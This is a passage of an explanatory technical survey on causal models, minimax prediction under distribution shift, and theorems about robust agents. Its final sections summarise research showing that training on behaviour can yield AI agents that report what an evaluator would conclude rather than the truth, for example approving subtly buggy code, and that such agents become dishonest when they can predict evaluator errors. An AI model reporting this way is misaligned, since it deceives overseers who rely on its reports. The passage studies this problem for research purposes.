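For discrete variables, Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the loop ends and that, with enough source data, the resulting classifier is within a chosen tolerance of the best. The proof assumes that the search in step 2 finds the maximum. A gradient-based search can stop too early and return a number too low to serve as a guarantee. In the example above, the search gave worst-case errors of 90% for the first classifier and 5% for Z, although the equations allow 100% and 10%. CRO still selected the classifier that uses only Z, but that classifier's error rate could be twice the 5% the search found.

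The second experiment uses coloured images of handwritten digits. The label records whether the digit is at least five, with some annotation errors. The colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one source domain and 80% in the other. The diagram marks only the mechanism for the colour. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), one of the methods compared, minimises the largest error over the source domains.

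| Classifier | Worst-case error found by Neural-TR |
|---|---|
| Ordinary risk minimization | 95% |
| Group DRO | 90% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 65% |
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Classifier trained on greyscale images | 25% |
| CRO | 25% |

CRO began with a random classifier. The first target domain it found had an almost perfect association between colour and label, so the next classifier relied on colour and had a worst-case error close to 100%. The search then found a domain with the opposite association. To do well in both domains, a classifier had to recognise the digit instead of using the colour. Jalaldoust and colleagues point out that the comparison with the other methods is not direct, because only CRO receives the diagram. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of knowing that only the colour can change than for the superiority of one training method.

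### When the diagram is wrong

These guarantees assume a correct diagram, and Jalaldoust and colleagues do not study what happens when it is wrong. An extra arrow or mark only enlarges the set of models, so the bound remains valid but may be higher than necessary. If the analyst marks every mechanism, including that of Y, any fixed classifier can be wrong for every patient in the worst target domain, so the bound is 100%.

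A missing arrow or mark is more dangerous because it can exclude the true model. Suppose a new measuring device in the target hospital makes Z copy Y only half the time, and W otherwise. The error of the classifier that uses Z can then reach 50%, five times its supposed maximum. The source data can refute part of the diagram. For example, if Z has the same mechanism in both sources, its distribution given Y and W must be the same in both. But the source data cannot show that the mechanism will stay the same in the target.

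Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that their method applies only to a narrow class of problems because it requires a causal graph, and that images and text are hard to describe with one. They suggest extending the method to partially known graphs.

### Agents that adapt to many shifts

A minimax predictor stays fixed while the environment varies. An agent, in the sense of Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, may instead change its policy once it knows which shift has occurred. A policy is a rule for choosing a decision from the available observations, and the agent's regret under a shift is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for that shift. They prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

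- The environment consists of variables with finitely many values, including all common causes, though the agent need not observe them all.
- The utility function is known, and the decision affects utility directly, without first changing the environment. Classification satisfies this condition, but a treatment that changes the patient's health does not.
- The best policy depends on the distribution of the environment, so no single policy is optimal everywhere.
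- The shifts include every local intervention and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as setting it to 1 or reversing it.

If the agent is optimal under all these shifts, its policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that influence utility. This holds for almost all environments; the exceptions are a few finely balanced ones in which some variables have no effect on expected utility. If the regret is small but not zero, the policies determine the probabilities approximately, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret. Very weak causal relations may then go undetected.

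The idea of the proof is to vary the mixture of interventions and record when the agent changes its decision. In a made-up example, an agent guesses a binary Y without seeing any covariates, and gets utility 1 for a correct guess. With probability q, an intervention sets X to 1, and otherwise an intervention sets Y to 0. If setting X to 1 gives Y = 1 with probability p, then Y = 1 has probability qp in the mixture. An optimal agent switches from guessing 0 to guessing 1 when

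qp = ½.

If the switch occurs at q = 0.625, p must be 0.8. Repeating the test with X set to 0 shows whether X affects Y. (If p is below ½, the second intervention has to set Y to 1 instead.) An agent with a regret of up to 0.02 may switch slightly too early or too late, so a switch at 0.625 shows only that p is between 0.784 and 0.816.

"Learned a causal model" therefore means that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's policies. The theorem does not show that the agent stores it in a recognisable form. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

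### Why a robust predictor may need less

This result is consistent with the earlier finding that X₁ + X₂ is the best predictor under every shift in X₁, whether or not the drug works. That predictor only has to handle shifts in one direction, while the agent in the theorem must adapt to interventions on every variable, including the outcome and hidden causes.

Suppose that an agent in the two-covariate example must also predict well when a hospital adds random variation with second moment g to X₂. As in the previous section, the best weight on X₂ is (gc + 1)/(g + 1), so anyone who observes the agent's weight can calculate the drug's effect c. If the agent's expected squared error is within 0.1 of the optimum when g = 9, its weight determines c to within about 0.11. With the same tolerance and g = 0.1, the weight determines c only to within about 3.3. The theorem does not strictly apply because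 the variables are continuous, but the example shows that larger shifts require the agent to know c more precisely.

The standard of success also differs, because the theorem requires a policy close to the best one for each shift separately, while a minimax predictor only has to minimize the worst-case risk. In the one-covariate example, the causal slope is minimax for unlimited shifts but has a regret of 0.64 when there is no shift. An analyst can use the causal slope without knowing how strong the confounding is, but an agent would need to know this to do well when there is no shift.

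Nor does the theorem show that training data contain the information such an agent needs, and observationally equivalent models may call for different policies.

### Predicting an agent from its past decisions

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how far an agent's behaviour in one environment can be predicted from its behaviour in another. They assume that the agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to an internal causal model. This model is a mathematical description of the agent's choices and need not correspond to any particular component. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its internal model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the training environment.

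In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to maximise a binary health outcome Y. Z is 1 if the patient's blood pressure is good, as it is for 40% of patients in training. The observer knows the distribution of Z and Y under each treatment. The system then chooses for patients who take a second drug that sets Z to 1. To find out which treatment it will choose, the observer can split the patients into two groups.

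For the 40% who would have had Z = 1 anyway, the second drug changes nothing. Half of them have a good outcome under treatment 0, and all of them under treatment 1. For the other 60%, the training environment never shows what happens when Z is 1. The internal model may contain any outcome for them, which leads to the following bounds:

| Treatment | Lowest possible share of good outcomes | Highest possible share |
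|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 100% |

According to the agent's internal model, treatment 1 may therefore be up to 80 percentage points better than treatment 0 or up to 40 points worse. Bellot and colleagues give two explicit models that agree on all the training observations. The shares for treatments 0 and 1 are 20% and 80% in the first model, and 80% and 40% in the second. The agent would choose treatment 1 under the first model and treatment 0 under the second.

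The observer can predict the agent's choice if the new situation was common enough in training. If a share q of the training patients had Z = 1, with the same outcome rates, treatment 1 would produce a good outcome in at least q of all cases, and treatment 0 in at most 1 − q/2. The agent is therefore certain to choose treatment 1 if q exceeds two thirds. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. They derive a necessary and sufficient condition for weak predictability. When it fails, each decision is optimal in some internal model that fits the observations.

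This uncertainty is about which treatment the agent will choose, not which treatment is better. A trial could establish that treatment 1 is better for patients taking the second drug, and the observer would still not know what the agent will choose, because the agent's internal model may be wrong about those patients. An observer who can run a copy of the agent in a simulation of the new situation can learn what it will choose without learning which treatment is better. The theorems on minimax predictors concern uncertainty about which treatment is better, so they would apply even to an analyst who wrote the predictor and knew exactly what it would output.

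### Different goals with the same training behaviour

Bellot and colleagues assume a known utility and an uncertain internal model. Conversely, an agent may have a correct causal model but pursue a goal other than the one its developers rewarded. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, for AI systems trained to report their beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts that the developers cannot check.

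They call a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions, U and Ũ, if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. Suppose that outside training, every policy optimal for Ũ does very badly by the standard of U. Their lemma states that if a training strategy may produce any agent optimal in training, it may produce one that pursues Ũ in a new environment.

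The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ in every environment. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U in training, so the strategy may produce it. But in some new environment, it does very badly under U.

One of their examples is an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. If all the training labels are right, a policy of reporting whether the code is correct and a policy of reporting what the engineer would conclude both get full reward. Suppose 10% of the programs the agent later receives contain bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The first policy would flag these programs, while the second would approve them. Friedl and colleagues prove the corresponding impossibility theorem for training with an evaluator who makes mistakes only outside training.

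The evaluator's errors in training make the problem worse if the agent can learn to predict them. To maximise its training reward, the agent must then reproduce those errors, so honest reporting is no longer optimal even in training. Friedl and colleagues show that every agent that is optimal in training is dishonest in this case, under assumptions taken partly from Richens and Everitt's theorem.

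When the evaluator is always right in training, the conclusion is weaker: training may produce the wrong goal. Friedl and colleagues assume that the training strategy is indifferent, meaning that for all the developers know, it could produce any of the agents that are optimal in training. In their abstract, they state more broadly that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. The proof does not cover a strategy whose algorithm is known to favour honest reporting over predicting the evaluator when both get the same reward. It also does not give a probability that training will produce the wrong goal.

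Likewise, a failure of identification does not determine what a training algorithm will produce. In the two-covariate example, the data do not determine the right predictor, but least squares with unlimited training data always returns X₁ + X₂, whether or not the drug works. For a neural network with many solutions that fit equally well, predicting the result of training requires evidence about which of them the training algorithm tends to find.
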